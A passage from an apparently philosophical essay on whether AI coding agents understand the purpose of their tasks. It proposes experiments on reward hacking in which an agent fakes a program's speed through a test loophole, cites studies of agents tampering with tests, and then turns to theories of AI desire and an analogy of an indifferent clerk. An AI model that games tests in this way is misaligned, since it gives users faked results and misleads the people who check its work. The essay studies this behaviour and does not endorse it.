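If *w* is 5, the agent works honestly when its chance of success is above two thirds and games the test when the chance is lower. Such an agent gives the user's purpose some weight, yet it would game hard problems more often, which is the pattern *Coding or Cheating?* found. But a fixed routine could produce the same pattern. An agent that tries the honest method until it has failed a few times, and then looks for a loophole, will also game hard problems more often. The invented wasp changes course in much the same way, because its urge to inspect the burrow fades with each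 failure.

### Taking the reason away

In a devaluation test, an experimenter makes a rat stop wanting a food. A similar test for a language model is to state why a task matters and then let the model find evidence that the reason no longer holds.

Suppose an agent has to speed up a program because a clinic needs it to sort scans before morning. A loophole would let the agent fake the speed. In half the runs, a note among the project's files mentions that the clinic has closed for good. In the other half, the note is about a different clinic that never used the program. Nobody tells the agent to stop, and the test still rewards a fast program. The explanations predict different results:

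| Explanation | If somebody asks beforehand what the work is for | When the clinic has closed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not represent the purpose | It cannot say | It carries on as before |
| It represents the purpose but does not use it | It can say | It carries on as before |
| The purpose counts but something else can outweigh it | It can say | It stops, asks, or starts gaming tasks that it would have done honestly |

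The last prediction follows from the calculation. With *w* at 5 and a 0.8 chance of success, honest work is worth 0.8 × 15 = 12 and gaming is worth 10, so the agent works honestly. Once the clinic has closed, a working program is worth nothing to anyone and *w* falls to 0. Honest work is then worth only 8 while gaming is still worth 10, so the agent fakes the speed. This worse behaviour shows that the agent had been working honestly because the clinic needed the program.

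The experimenter would have to vary the difficulty. If the chance of success were 0.5, honest work would be worth 7.5 even while the clinic was open, so the agent would game the test in both cases and appear not to use the purpose. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* found that small changes to a prompt had large effects on such behaviour, so the experimenter would also need several paraphrases of each note to show whether its meaning or its wording made the difference.

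The agent also needs an easy way to stop, because otherwise it might carry on just to follow orders. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 experiments that gave this option to 20,111 agents from six leading models. The agents were told not to tamper with the tests, and to write "ABORT" and explain why if they could not complete the task as specified. An honest agent could solve the problem and fail a faulty test, or stop and report the fault. An agent that gamed the test therefore could not have been confused about the rule or lacked an alternative.

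If an agent stopped when the clinic closed, it might still be following a pattern from its training text, which contains many stories of people abandoning pointless work. Using a reason that nobody had written about would make this less likely. Researchers could also look inside the model for activity that represents the clinic's need, and change it as others changed the routes in the Sokoban network. If the agent then behaved as though the clinic had closed, even though the note was about another clinic, its representation of the reason would be influencing its choice.

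### Whether a computer has to care

Some philosophers would deny that passing any of these tests shows that an agent grasps why a task matters. John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence was that computers don't give a damn. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden argued that computers have no needs, so nothing matters to them, and that the goals we attribute to a computer belong to the people who use it. On this view, a coding agent may write correctly that patients are waiting for their scans, but because nothing matters to it, it can't understand why that is important.

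Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some AI systems, called *language agents*, already have beliefs, desires and plans. A language agent combines a language model with written records of what the agent has observed and what it wants. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a well-known group of these agents in 2023 and put them in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent begins with a written description of its job, relationships and goals, and adds its observations to a record. The language model uses the relevant parts of this record to draw general conclusions and write a plan for the day, which the agent can revise when something unexpected happens.

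One agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited all the residents, asked what they would like to do there, and used their answers in its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare this agent with several theories of desire. On one popular theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. The agent meets this condition because its actions tended to bring about a party. It also qualifies under Dennett's intentional stance, because it would be hard to say what its many conversations had in common without referring to the party.

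The main exception Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss is the theory that desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. If computers cannot feel anything, this theory implies that they have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person could act from duty without pleasure. They add that if intelligent aliens arrived, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious.

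Their case is strong if a desire is something that guides action. The sentence about the party represents a goal, and an experimenter could easily test its role by deleting it and checking whether the agent still sent out invitations. But this condition is easy to meet, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on some of these theories a simple program trained by reward has beliefs as well. Haugeland and Boden could agree that the agent works towards a party and still deny that it cares whether anyone comes.

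### The indifferent clerk

The argument from caring assumes that nobody can understand why something matters without its mattering to them. People give us reason to doubt this.

Suppose a clerk types old donor records into a blood bank's computer. She knows that hospitals use the records to trace infected blood, but she doesn't care about this and works only for the hourly pay. She still knows that a wrong donation number could be disastrous and that a misspelt street hardly matters. When she reaches a box of records for blood that the bank destroyed before any hospital used it, she realises that typing them is pointless. She may type them anyway, because she gets the same pay.

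The clerk understands the reason for her job as well as a devoted colleague does, but only the colleague would put the box aside, as the farmer's daughter put down her bucket when the horses were safe. An observer who watched only whether the clerk stopped would wrongly conclude that she didn't know what the records were for. To find out what she understands, we would have to ask her, or offer her the same pay for leaving out whatever was useless. Similarly, a coding agent that carries on after the clinic has closed may understand the reason for its task but be indifferent to it.

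A defender of Haugeland could reply that the clerk does care about some things, such as her wages and not receiving infected blood herself. Perhaps she understands why the records matter to patients only because her own health matters to her. This is a better argument, and the clerk is not a counterexample to it, because she, like any ordinary person, cares about something. But it now requires only that an agent care about something, not about the purpose of the task, and the defender still has to explain what an agent without cares would get wrong. Such an agent might not know how it feels to need the blood, but a healthy doctor may not know that either. If the agent could tell which mistakes were serious, notice when the work had become pointless, and weigh its purpose sensibly against others in new situations, it would be hard to name anything it had failed to understand about the reason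 for the work.

Caroline Arruda and Daniel Povinelli make a related distinction in their work on chimpanzees. An animal's action is *reason-directed* if the animal responds to something that is in fact a reason for the action. It is *reason-considered* if the animal also thinks about the reason as a reason and takes it as its own. For example, a chimpanzee that goes to a tree because the fruit is ripe can act on a good reason without asking whether the reason is good. They argue that chimpanzees are capable of reason-directed action but may not be capable of reason-considered action.

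The clerk can consider the hospitals' reason and explain it to a new colleague, but she doesn't take it as her own. She types for the money. When o3 judged that its plan went against the user's intention, it was at least assessing an action in light of a reason. But it did so when METR asked, after making the plan. An agent would give better evidence of having taken a user's reason as its own if it found the loophole, said nothing about it because nobody had asked, and did the work properly.
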